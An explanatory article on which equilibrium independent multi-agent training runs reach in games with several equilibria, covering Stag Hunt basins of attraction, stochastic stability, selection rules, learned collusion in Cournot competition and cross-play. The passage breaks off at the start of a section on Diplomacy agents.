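# When a Game Has Several Equilibria: Which One Independent Training Runs Learn, and How to Tell Whether They Agree

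## What does it mean for a game to have more than one equilibrium?

In game theory, a game is any situation in which two or more decision makers, called players, each choose an action, and the result for each depends on what all of them chose. A description of a game lists the players, the actions available to each, and a payoff function for each, which assigns a number to every combination of actions. Higher numbers are better for that player. A strategy is a player's complete plan for choosing. It can be a pure strategy, which selects one action, or a mixed strategy, which gives probabilities to several actions and which the player judges by its average payoff.

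A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero whatever they do. With two players, one side's gain is then exactly the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not add up to a constant, so the players can gain together or lose together. Two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge are not in a zero-sum game, because they disagree about who should cross first but both want to avoid a collision.

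The usual notion of a solution is the Nash equilibrium: a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In symbols, a set of strategies $s^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $s_i$,

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*),$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s average payoff and $s_{-i}^*$ stands for the strategies of everyone else. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that mixed strategies count. They have to count. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, somebody always wants to switch, and the only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time.

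Nash's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, and often there are more. Multiple equilibria are a problem for the original argument for Nash equilibrium, as van Damme explains in the survey *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002). Suppose a theory of rational play recommends one strategy to each player, and the players know the theory. Unless the recommended strategies form a Nash equilibrium, some player has a reason to depart from them, so the theory defeats itself. This argument assumes that the theory makes a single recommendation, but it doesn't show which equilibrium to recommend when a game has several. Choosing among them is the problem of equilibrium selection.

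### Stag Hunt

Two hunters set out separately. Each can hunt a stag, which takes both of them to bring down, or catch a hare alone. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the hunter who chooses the row.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the other hunter goes for the stag, a hunter gets 4 by joining in and 3 by hunting a hare. If the other goes for a hare, a hunter gets 0 by waiting alone for the stag and still gets 3 by hunting a hare. So stag-stag and hare-hare are both equilibria. There is also a mixed one. When the other hunter chooses stag with probability $p$, stag yields $4p$ on average and hare yields 3, and the two are equal at $p = 3/4$. If both hunters choose stag with probability $3/4$, neither can improve by changing alone. Each gets 3 on average, the same as from always hunting a hare, and in an average of three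 hunts out of eight, one waits for the stag while the other hunts a hare. Van Damme cites a 1993 result of Gul and co-authors that, outside degenerate cases, a game with $k$ pure equilibria ($k$ at least 1) has at least $2k - 1$ equilibria in all, so a game with two pure equilibria has at least one more.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten defined two criteria for choosing between equilibria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player at least as high a payoff, and at least one player a higher payoff. Stag-stag payoff-dominates hare-hare because each player gets 4 instead of 3.

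Risk dominance compares how much players lose by deviating alone from each equilibrium. A hunter who switches alone loses 4 − 3 = 1 at stag-stag and 3 − 0 = 3 at hare-hare. In a game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two players' losses is larger. The products here are 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, a quicker test gives the same answer. If a hunter has no idea what the other will do and treats it as a coin flip, stag averages 2 and hare averages 3, so hare is the safer choice.

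In the stag hunt, payoff dominance and risk dominance select different equilibria, and the definition of Nash equilibrium does not determine which criterion to use. Harsanyi and Selten favoured the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but Harsanyi retracted that view in 1995 and adopted risk dominance as the relevant criterion.

Risk dominance also depends on the lone stag hunter's payoff, which is 0 here and occurs in neither pure equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses a Stag Hunt in which that payoff is 1. The payoffs at the pure equilibria are unchanged, but the products of the deviation losses are now 1 for stag and 4 for hare, and the probability of the other player choosing stag at which a hunter is indifferent falls from 3/4 to 2/3. If the lone hunter's payoff rises above 2, stag becomes risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. Since papers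 use different payoffs under the same name, a finding about one Stag Hunt may not carry over to another.

### Chicken

In Stag Hunt both players at least agree on which equilibrium they would like. In Chicken they don't. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. These are the payoffs in Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, a paper on agents that take account of each other's learning:

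| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Straight** | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

If the other driver goes straight, a driver gets −1 for swerving and −100 for crashing. If the other driver swerves, a driver gets 1 for going straight and 0 for swerving. The pure equilibria are therefore the two outcomes in which exactly one driver swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. Both swerving is a decent outcome for the pair, but it isn't an equilibrium because either driver could get 1 instead of 0 by going straight.

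Neither criterion selects between the two pure equilibria. Neither equilibrium payoff-dominates the other, since the drivers rank them in opposite order. They also tie on risk, because in each one the swerving driver would lose 99 by switching and the other driver would lose 1, so the product of the losses is 99 in both. The only equilibrium that treats the drivers alike is mixed. Each driver swerves with probability 0.99, they crash on average once in 10,000 meetings, and each has an average payoff of −0.01, slightly worse than if both always swerved.

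### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Repeating a game can create many more equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. In the version Willi and colleagues use, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. (Their printed table has 0, −3 in both cells where only one player defects, but the upper one must be −3, 0 for the game to be a prisoner's dilemma.) Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the game is played once.

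In the iterated version, the same two players play repeatedly, and each round counts for slightly less than the one before, by a factor of 0.96 in Willi and colleagues' version. Players can now respond to earlier moves. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for this game, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Against a tit-for-tat player, cooperating forever gives a total of −1/(1 − 0.96) = −25. Defecting forever gives 0 once and −2 in every later round, for a total of −48, and alternating between the two moves gives about −36.7. Cooperation is the best reply, and two tit-for-tat players always cooperate with each other, so they are in equilibrium. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, with a total of −50 each.

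Infinitely many other equilibria lie between and around these two. Garrido-Merchán uses the version of the folk theorem from Fudenberg and Maskin (1986). Under that theorem, if the players care enough about the future, every pair of average payoffs they could jointly produce results from some equilibrium, provided each player gets strictly more than the worst the other could force on them, which here is −2 a round. Garrido-Merchán concludes that reporting that two agents reached "an equilibrium" of this game conveys almost nothing unless the report specifies which one.

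### Why two-player zero-sum games are different

A two-player zero-sum game can also have many equilibria, but this causes no problem. Each player gets the same payoff in all of them, called the value of the game, and if the two players use strategies from different equilibria, those strategies also form an equilibrium.

The proof takes a few lines. Let $v(a, b)$ be what player 1 receives and player 2 pays, and let $(a, b)$ and $(a', b')$ be two equilibria. Then

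$$v(a, b) \ge v(a', b) \ge v(a', b').$$

The left-hand inequality holds because $a$ is player 1's best reply to $b$. The right-hand one holds because player 2 wants $v$ to be small and $b'$ is the best reply to $a'$. Swapping the two equilibria gives $v(a', b') \ge v(a, b') \ge v(a, b)$. Both chains can hold only if all four numbers are equal, so the two equilibria have the same value, and so does the pair $(a', b)$. This pair is also an equilibrium, because player 1 can't get more than the value against $b$, and player 2 can't push $v$ below it against $a'$. Game theorists call this property interchangeability.

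Both properties fail in Stag Hunt. Each hunter gets 4 in the stag equilibrium and 3 in the hare equilibrium. If one hunts stag while the other hunts hare, they get 0 and 3 respectively, and either could do better by switching. The loss is larger in Chicken, where one driver goes straight and the other swerves in each pure equilibrium. If each driver follows the equilibrium in which they go straight, both lose 100, even though each is playing an equilibrium strategy.

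In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that has learned its half of one equilibrium is still guaranteed its equilibrium payoff on average against an opponent playing its half of another. General-sum games don't provide this guarantee, so the payoffs of two separately trained agents can depend on whether they learned the same equilibrium.

### Three kinds of non-uniqueness

"The same thing" is slippery, because equilibria can differ in more than one way.

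Some differ in payoff. Stag-stag and hare-hare are the plain case, and here the choice of equilibrium makes players richer or poorer.

Other equilibria are relabellings of each other. Suppose two oncoming drivers each choose to keep left or right, and each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. Swapping the labels "left" and "right" leaves the game unchanged but turns the keep-left equilibrium into the keep-right one. No criterion based on payoffs can distinguish the two, so the players need a convention from outside the game. Either convention works if both drivers follow it, but if one keeps left and the other keeps right, both get 0. The categories can overlap. In Chicken, exchanging the drivers turns one pure equilibrium into the other, but each driver much prefers the one in which the other driver swerves.

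Equilibria can also differ only in situations that are never reached, and this last kind is the easiest to overlook. Willi and colleagues also study a small Ultimatum game in which a proposer with \$10 offers either an even split or \$8 for the proposer and \$2 for the responder. The responder always accepts the even split but may accept or reject the uneven one, and rejection leaves both with nothing. If the responder would accept the uneven offer with probability $q$, the proposer expects $8q$ from making it and 5 from the even split, so the even split is a best choice for any $q$ up to 5/8. When the proposer chooses the even split, the responder gets 5 whatever $q$ is, because the uneven offer is never made. Every value of $q$ from 0 to 5/8 therefore gives a separate equilibrium, but an observer could not tell them apart by watching the game because play is the same in all of them.

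Those unreached situations still affect the outcome. The proposer is fair only because the responder would probably turn down \$2 otherwise, even though that means getting nothing. Van Damme calls such threats incredible and describes how they led game theorists to look for stricter definitions of equilibrium. Under a definition that admits only threats a player would want to carry out, the whole family of fair equilibria disappears and only the accepted \$8 offer remains.

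### Solutions that exist and solutions that runs learn

In machine learning, an agent's strategy is its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, usually a table or a neural network. The policy's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine what the rule does. A single round of Stag Hunt needs only one parameter, which sets the probability of choosing stag. For the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Willi and colleagues give each agent five: one for the probability of cooperating in the first round, and one for the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible combinations of moves in the previous round. If both agents always cooperate, three of the five are never used. Tit-for-tat differs from grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, only in the parameter for what to do after having defected against a cooperator. Two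 tit-for-tat agents therefore behave the same as two grim-trigger agents until one agent defects.

A training run starts the agents' parameters at random values, lets the agents play, and changes each agent's parameters in many small steps in the direction that raises its own payoff. A random seed is the number that initialises the computer's random number generator, and so fixes both the starting values and the chance events during play. Repeating a run with the same seed, hardware and software should give the same result. Independent runs use the same procedure and differ only in their seeds.

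The number of equilibria depends only on the game, but which of them training runs learn also depends on the algorithm and the distribution of starting values. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) start from this distinction in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*. An earlier theorem guarantees that ordinary gradient learning will settle at a stable Nash equilibrium if it begins close enough to one. The theorem doesn't establish which equilibrium a run reaches from an arbitrary start. That depends on each equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning ends at that equilibrium.

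A game can also have an equilibrium that learners almost never reach. Stag Hunt has three equilibria, but in practice gradient learners find only two, the one where both hunters choose stag and the one where both choose hare. If the hunters choose stag with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first hunter's average payoff is $3 + p_1(4p_2 - 3)$. That hunter therefore gains by raising $p_1$ when $p_2$ is above 3/4 and by lowering it when $p_2$ is below 3/4, and the same holds for the second hunter with the roles swapped. In the mixed equilibrium both probabilities are exactly 3/4, so learning moves the hunters to stag if both start slightly above it and to hare if both start slightly below.

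Willi and colleagues trained networks to represent update functions, which are rules for changing a policy. They proved that the equations these functions must satisfy can have more than one solution, but their separate training runs kept arriving at similar solutions.

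## What decides which equilibrium a training run reaches?

If a learning rule has no randomness, each starting point leads to a single end point, and the basins of attraction divide up the space of starting points. The boundary between two basins is thin. Starts exactly on it usually lead to an unstable equilibrium, such as the mixed one in Stag Hunt, and starts on either side lead elsewhere. If the starting values are random, the chance of reaching an equilibrium is the share of starts that lie in its basin. Stag Hunt is small enough that we can calculate this share exactly.

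### Stag Hunt under two update rules

Let $p$ and $q$ be the two hunters' probabilities of choosing stag, with the original payoffs, where a lone stag hunter gets 0. The first hunter's average payoff, $3 + p(4q - 3)$, has slope $4q - 3$ in $p$, and under gradient ascent each hunter moves up its own slope. In the limit of very small steps,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 4q - 3, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = 4p - 3.$$

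The rule is "projected" gradient ascent because any step that would take a probability below 0 or above 1 stops at that limit.

The outcome is clear when both hunters start on the same side of 3/4. When they start on opposite sides, adding and subtracting the two equations settles it:

$$\frac{d(p+q)}{dt} = 4\left(p + q - \tfrac{3}{2}\right), \qquad \frac{d(p-q)}{dt} = -4(p - q).$$

The difference between $p$ and $q$ shrinks, while their sum rises if it starts above 3/2 and falls if it starts below. So the line $p + q = 3/2$ separates the starts that reach stag from those that reach hare. The starts above it form a triangle with corners at (1/2, 1), (1, 1/2) and (1, 1), whose area is 1/8. If the starting values of $p$ and $q$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, 12.5% of runs reach stag and 87.5% reach hare.

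Now keep the game and the starts, and change only the rule. Replicator dynamics come from evolutionary biology, where they describe a population in which each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. They also describe learning by individuals. Garrido-Merchán cites a 1997 result of Börgers and Sarin about an agent that makes an action more likely each time it plays it, in proportion to the payoff it received. As the adjustments become very small, such agents follow the replicator equation over any fixed stretch of time. For the first hunter, stag pays $4q$ and the average is $3 + p(4q-3)$, so stag's excess is $(1-p)(4q-3)$ and

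$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(4q-3), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = q(1-q)(4p-3).$$

The directions are the same as before. Only the speeds differ, because the factor $p(1-p)$ slows down a hunter who is already nearly certain.

To find the boundary, divide one equation by the other and separate the variables:

$$\frac{4p-3}{p(1-p)}\,dp = \frac{4q-3}{q(1-q)}\,dq.$$

The left side equals $\left(-\frac{3}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p}\right)dp$, which integrates to $-\ln[p^3(1-p)]$, and the right side works the same way. The ratio of $p^3(1-p)$ to $q^3(1-q)$ therefore stays constant along every path. The boundary consists of the paths that end at the mixed equilibrium (3/4, 3/4), where the ratio is 1, so on the boundary

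$$p^3(1-p) = q^3(1-q).$$

The diagonal $p = q$ also solves this equation, but the hunters move away from the mixed equilibrium along it. The boundary is the other branch, which runs from corner (0, 1) to corner (1, 0) and crosses the diagonal only at (3/4, 3/4).

For the area, divide out the factor $p - q$, which leaves $p^2 + pq + q^2 = (p+q)(p^2+q^2)$. In polar coordinates, with $p = r\cos\varphi$ and $q = r\sin\varphi$, the curve is $r = (1 + \sin\varphi\cos\varphi)/(\sin\varphi + \cos\varphi)$, and the hare side has area

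$$\frac{1}{2}\int_0^{\pi/2} r^2\, d\varphi = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{3\pi}{16} \approx 0.839.$$

That leaves $3/4 - 3\pi/16$, about 16.1%, for stag.

The curve lies on or below the line $p + q = 3/2$, so every start that reaches stag under gradient ascent also does so under replicator dynamics. About 3.6% of all starts reach hare under gradient ascent but stag under replicator dynamics. One of them is (0.5, 0.95). Under gradient ascent, the first hunter's probability of playing stag rises at speed 0.8 while the second's falls at speed 1, and the pair ends at hare. Under replicator dynamics, the second hunter's probability falls at a speed of only about 0.05 because it is close to 1. The first's rises at 0.2 and passes 3/4 before the second's drops below it. A figure like "learning reaches stag one time in eight" therefore depends on the update rule and the distribution of starts as much as on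 the game.

Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, did this calculation for a Stag Hunt with different payoffs. The risk-dominant equilibrium attracts about 73.64% of uniformly random starting points, and the other pure equilibrium attracts about 26.36%. The method above gives the same split when the indifference probability is 2/3 instead of 3/4. They also proved a general form of the constant ratio. In a two-player coordination game with a fully mixed equilibrium, the difference between the players' distances from that equilibrium stays constant along a path, where distance is Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This makes it possible to predict where a path ends from where it starts, without simulating it.

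More broadly, they proposed judging a game by the average over its equilibria, with each weighted by the size of its basin. The usual measure, the price of anarchy, compares the best possible outcome with the worst equilibrium. For one family of coordination games, the price of anarchy grows without limit in proportion to a parameter $w$, but the basin-weighted version stays between 1.15 and 1.21 because the very bad equilibria have small basins. These figures hold for replicator dynamics and uniform starts, and a different learning rule would give different figures. Replicator dynamics and gradient ascent both belong to a larger family of rules. Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues (2024) studied this family in *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games* to ask whether self-interested learners tend to find the socially best equilibrium.

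### What theory guarantees for policy gradients

Real training runs estimate slopes from sampled play, in games with many states. The strongest general results there are local. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, considered games that move between a finite number of states, with every player adjusting a table of action probabilities by projected gradient steps. They call an equilibrium $\pi^*$ stable if

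$$\langle v(\pi), \pi - \pi^* \rangle < 0$$

for all other policies $\pi$ close to it, where $v(\pi)$ collects all the players' gradients. In words, the combined gradient near the equilibrium always points at least partly back towards it. Their first theorem concerns runs that begin in some neighbourhood of a stable equilibrium. For any $\delta > 0$, such a run converges to the equilibrium with probability at least $1 - \delta$, provided that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and are small enough to begin with.

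Both pure equilibria of Stag Hunt pass the test. The mixed one fails because when both hunters' probabilities are slightly above 3/4, the gradients push them higher. The theorem therefore applies to both the stag and hare outcomes and doesn't favour either.

Giannou and colleagues also proved how fast runs converge. One result covers gradients estimated with Reinforce, the basic method that multiplies an episode's reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken. With these estimates, the squared distance to an equilibrium that meets a somewhat stricter condition shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of episodes. When the equilibrium is in pure strategies, a small change to the projection step makes a successful run reach it exactly after finitely many updates.

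Giannou and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem has to be local. First, a game may have several attractors, including cycles that are not equilibria. Second, however close a run starts, an unlucky series of samples can push it out of the basin, perhaps permanently. In games with a strong overall structure, the basins fill the whole space apart from a negligible set, so a run can only end at an equilibrium. The theorem does not give the size of the neighbourhood, which is crucial in practice. Giannou and colleagues also leave for future work the two settings closest to current practice, softmax policies (where a smooth function turns unrestricted numbers into probabilities) and neural networks.

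### Where differences between runs come from

Runs can reach different equilibria because they start from different values, but the uniform distribution used above varies those values more than many training runs would. A new neural-network policy often gives its actions roughly equal probabilities. If both hunters start with a probability of stag below 3/4, both probabilities fall from the first step. Leaving sampling noise aside, a procedure that always starts them between 0.25 and 0.75 will therefore end at hare every time, under either rule. Separate runs would then agree perfectly because of their initialisation, even though the game has two pure equilibria.

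Sampling noise matters most near a boundary, but it can also move a run a long way in one step. Suppose both hunters choose stag with probability 0.99. The true slope for the first hunter is 0.96. About once in a hundred rounds, that hunter chooses hare and gets 3, and Reinforce then returns an estimate of −3/0.01 = −300. With a step size of 0.001, this one sample moves the hunter's probability of choosing stag from 0.99 to 0.69. Once that probability is below 3/4, the other hunter does better by hunting hare. Giannou and colleagues bound the variance of the estimate by a quantity inversely proportional to the smallest action probability, so the bound grows without limit as a policy becomes certain. They mix in a little uniformly random play, which caps the variance but adds a small bias, and they shrink both the mixing and the steps over time.

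Exploration can do more than add noise, because it can remove an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán describes the small-step limit of a form of Q-learning, in which agents learn a value for each action and choose better actions more often, with a temperature $\tau$ that sets how random the choice is. The limit is the replicator equation plus a term that pushes probabilities towards equality, in the way that mutation would in a population. The system rests where

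$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{4q-3}{\tau}, \qquad \ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{4p-3}{\tau}.$$

For small $\tau$ these equations have three solutions, each close to one of the game's three equilibria. Above $\tau \approx 0.28$ only the solution on the hare side remains, so every run goes there wherever it starts. If training starts at a high $\tau$ and lowers it slowly, all runs may therefore settle near hare before the stag solution exists.

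The order of updates can also matter. Suppose the hunters start at (0.55, 0.93) with a step size of 0.1. If they update simultaneously, they move to (0.622, 0.85), the sum stays below 3/2, and they end at hare. If the second hunter instead responds to the first hunter's new value, the second hunter's value falls only to about 0.879, and the pair ends at stag. When agents train on separate machines, the order may vary by accident from run to run. When the code fixes the order, it is part of the procedure and is the same in every run.

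Parameterisation also belongs to the procedure. Suppose each hunter stores an unrestricted number $\theta$, converts it to a probability by $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and does gradient ascent on $\theta$. The chain rule brings in the factor $p(1-p)$ twice, so that

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2(4q-3).$$

A hunter who almost always picks the same action now changes even more slowly than under replicator dynamics. If the starting probabilities are still uniform, about 20% of runs reach stag, compared with 12.5% when the hunters adjust $p$ directly. Both procedures could fairly be called "policy gradient". Rules that anticipate the other player's learning also move the boundary, and designers often intend them to enlarge the basin of a better equilibrium.

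### When the noise never stops

If the agents keep making occasional mistakes, a run no longer settles permanently at one equilibrium, and if it is long enough it visits all of them. The starting point then has no effect on the long-run average, which depends on the share of time the run spends at each equilibrium. Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and independently Young, developed this idea in 1993. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if its long-run share of time stays above zero as the rate of mistakes goes to zero.

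A simplified version of the Kandori, Mailath and Rob model shows how the counting works. Ten hunters meet each season. Each hunter looks at the whole group's choices last season and picks the better reply, which is stag if more than 75% chose stag and hare otherwise. Then, with probability $\varepsilon$, each hunter independently does the opposite of what it intended.

If everyone intends stag, it takes three simultaneous mistakes to bring the share playing stag down to 70% and make hare the better reply. If everyone intends hare, it takes eight to bring that share up to 80% and make stag the better reply. For small $\varepsilon$, the chance of leaving stag in a given season is of order $\varepsilon^3$ and the chance of leaving hare is of order $\varepsilon^8$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the group leaves stag after 14 seasons on average and leaves hare after about 2.7 million. It intends stag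 in about five seasons in a million, and that share goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, so only hare is stochastically stable.

The numbers 3 and 8 are in effect the widths of the two basins, measured in mistakes. Basins still matter when noise persists, but their effect then depends on how hard they are to leave. In symmetric two-player, two-action games, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the harder one to leave if all mistakes are equally likely and the group is large enough that rounding doesn't matter.

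Games with more equilibria need a general method for counting mistakes. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) describes one. The resistance of a transition is the power of $\varepsilon$ in its probability, so a transition that needs no mistake has resistance zero. A state's stochastic potential is the smallest total resistance of any set of transitions that gives every other state a single route to it. The stochastically stable states are those with the lowest stochastic potential. For the ten hunters, the stochastic potential is 3 for everyone hunting hare and 8 for everyone hunting stag.

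The mistakes need not be equally likely. In log-linear learning one agent at a time reconsiders, and chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the action's payoff against what the others are doing now, so costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. A high $\beta$ means little noise. Garrido-Merchán computed the long-run shares exactly for two agents in the Stag Hunt where the lone stag hunter gets 1 instead of 0:

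| $\beta$ | Share of time at stag-stag (4 each) | Share of time at hare-hare (3 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.259 | 0.427 |
| 2 | 0.115 | 0.853 |
| 10 | 0.0000454 | 0.99995 |

Under this rule, persistent exploration selects the equilibrium worth 3 over the one worth 4. Garrido-Merchán concludes that more samples, a larger network or a better learning rate would not close the gap. That is right about the rule's long-run behaviour, but it doesn't apply to every independent learner that explores. The selection depends on the rule, and some other rules that also explore forever lead to stag.

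### Rules that select a different equilibrium

One such rule, from Marden and co-authors, gives each agent a mood. A content agent repeats its last action and very rarely tries another, while a discontent agent picks an action at random. After any change, an agent becomes content again with probability $\varepsilon^{1-r}$, where $r$ is its reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Becoming content therefore has a resistance of $1 - r$ for each agent, and the total resistance is lowest at the outcome with the highest sum of rewards, which in Stag Hunt is both players hunting stag. The selected outcome need not be an equilibrium. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, the rule selects mutual cooperation, even though either player could gain by defecting.

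Zhang and colleagues extended rules like these from one-shot games to games with several stages and states. In their framework, a "critic" estimates the value to each agent of each combination of actions at each state, including future rewards, and an "actor" applies the chosen one-shot rule at that state as though those estimates were the payoffs. Because the estimates keep changing while the rule runs, the proof starts at the last stage, where the payoffs are fixed and the one-shot theory applies directly. The estimates for the previous stage therefore converge, and a rule given converging estimates behaves in the long run as it would if given the final ones. Repeating this argument extends the selection property to each earlier stage.

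Two experiments on a two-stage Stag Hunt differed only in the actor's learning rule. Two agents who both choose stag in both stages get 3.75 each at the end, while a pair that catches a hare together gets 1 each. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates with different random seeds, the actor with log-linear learning came to choose hare, and the actor with the mood rule came to choose stag. Controlling the outcome this way requires each agent to observe the others' actions and store a value for every joint action, which independent learners don't do.

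A different design connects exploration to satisfaction. Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, introduced it for one-shot games, and Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, extended it to games with many states, discounted future payoffs and noisy observation. Learning proceeds in long epochs:

1. Each player holds a belief about the others' policies, plays a slightly randomised best reply to it, and keeps that policy fixed for the whole epoch.
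2. At the end, each player decides with a fixed probability whether to test the belief against what it observed.
3. If the test rejects the belief, the player draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the player may still explore, which means drawing a new belief anyway, with probability $\xi^{f_i(V_i)}$. Here $\xi$ is a small number, $V_i$ is the payoff that player $i$ expects under its belief, and $f_i$ is a positive, increasing function that the designer chooses.
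4. Each player switches to the slightly randomised best reply to its current belief.

Since $\xi$ is less than 1, a player who expects a high payoff rarely explores. Wang and Wu proved that, as $\xi$ goes to zero, a combination of beliefs and policies is stochastically stable if and only if all the beliefs are accurate to within a set tolerance and the combination maximises

$$\min_i f_i(V_i)$$

among all those with accurate beliefs. Under their conditions on the parameters, accurate beliefs imply an approximate Nash equilibrium. The rule therefore selects the approximate equilibrium in which the least satisfied player is as satisfied as possible.

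In the one-shot Stag Hunt with $f_i(x) = x$ and $\xi = 0.1$, a player whose belief passes the test explores with probability of about 0.001 at hare and about 0.0001 at stag. The rule selects stag, whereas the ten error-prone hunters end at hare in the same game. Those hunters needed eight mistakes to leave hare and three to leave stag. In Wang and Wu's dynamics, one exploration can be enough to unravel any equilibrium, because a player with a strange new belief behaves in a way that makes everyone else's belief fail its test, and failed tests lead to new beliefs without further exploration. This assumes that a sufficiently disruptive belief always exists. Selection then depends on how often the first exploration happens, which is largely determined by the least satisfied player.

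In Chicken, the max-min criterion selects the mixed equilibrium if both drivers have the same $f$ and the tolerances are small enough, even though ordinary gradient learners almost never reach it. This is because both drivers get −0.01 in the mixed equilibrium, while the driver who swerves in a pure equilibrium gets −1. If one driver's $f$ always gives lower values than the other's, that driver is the most likely to upset any arrangement, and the rule selects the equilibrium where it goes straight. The driver who is harder to satisfy therefore does better, as Yang and Wu also found in the one-shot case.

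### Collusion as a selected equilibrium

Wang and Wu apply the theorem to Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms produce whole units at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. In the one-shot equilibrium, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If each made 3, they would earn 18 apiece, the highest profit they can both earn, but either could then raise its profit to 20 by making 4.

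When the game repeats, the firms can sustain the profit of 18 by threatening to punish cheating. A firm that cheats gains 2 once and loses 2 in each later period that both firms produce 4 units, so two periods of punishment deter a firm that is patient enough. Producing 4 units each for ever is still an equilibrium, just as permanent defection is in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. A rule that maximises the lowest profit doesn't choose this competitive outcome if another equilibrium is better for both firms.

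Their formal result uses an index that is 0 when the least profitable firm earns the lowest profit any firm earns in the competitive equilibrium, and 1 when it earns an equal share of the highest possible joint profit. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough past periods and observe one another's output accurately enough, there are learning parameters for which every stochastically stable outcome has an index above 0. If the firms are also identical, the least profitable firm's profit can come arbitrarily close to the highest profit possible with equal outputs. Longer memory never lowers the selected minimum profit, as the firms estimate it, because a firm can ignore the additional periods it remembers, so every old candidate is still available.

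Wang and Wu call collusion inevitable under these conditions, even though nobody programmed the firms to maximise joint profit. But the result depends heavily on the conditions. Dissatisfied firms have to explore more, by a specific formula. The firms also need a model of the market, a common timetable of epochs, and repeated restarts of the game to gather data about its opening periods. The theorem shows that a learning rule can have a built-in bias toward collusive equilibria. Whether the pricing software that companies use has a similar bias is an empirical question.

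### Long-run theorems and finite runs

Stochastic stability first takes the limit of an infinitely long run, then lets the noise go to zero. Lowering the noise sharpens the prediction but lengthens the run needed before it applies, which can far exceed any training budget.

With a noise level of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the ten hunters leave stag after about 8,800 seasons on average, and hare after more than 200 trillion. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, leaving stag takes about 8.4 million seasons on average, so a group that starts there has an 89% chance of staying throughout a run of a million seasons, even though, by the theorem, its long-run share of time at stag is practically zero. Garrido-Merchán's two agents, at $\beta = 10$, take about 44,000 revisions on average to move from stag to hare, so a run of 10,000 revisions that begins at stag will usually end there.

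The rules designed to select better equilibria have the same problem. In the one-shot Stag Hunt with $\xi = 0.1$, Yang and Wu's conditions require tests that err less than once in a hundred million, and each epoch has to be long enough to supply the data for them. Lowering $\xi$ both lengthens the epochs and makes exploration rarer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are asymptotic and that they have no convergence rates. Their experiment did show the predicted selection within 10,000 updates, so selection is not always slow. But that was a two-stage game with two actions per player, and they lowered the log-linear noise gradually from a level at which agents still moved around freely.

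Many training procedures start with a lot of exploration and reduce it on a schedule. Early on, the noise from exploration can move a run from one basin of attraction to another, and the direction it tends to move depends on the basins' widths. Later the noise is too weak to do this, and the run ends at the equilibrium of whichever basin it is in by then.

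## Do independent runs of the same algorithm find the same equilibrium?

If training reaches equilibrium $i$ with probability $p_i$, two independent runs reach the same one with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. The gradient learners in Stag Hunt end at hare in 87.5% of runs and at stag in 12.5%, so two runs agree about 78% of the time. If two oncoming drivers must keep to the same side of the road and training favours neither side, two runs agree 50% of the time. In larger games nobody can calculate the $p_i$, so researchers train the same algorithm several times and let agents from different runs play together, a test called cross-play.

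### Two runs of a Diplomacy agent

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. In a draw, each surviving player's score is proportional to the square of the number of centres they control. The scores always add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average 14.3% each. This makes the game effectively zero-sum, but the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games don't apply, because two players can gain together at the expense of the other five.

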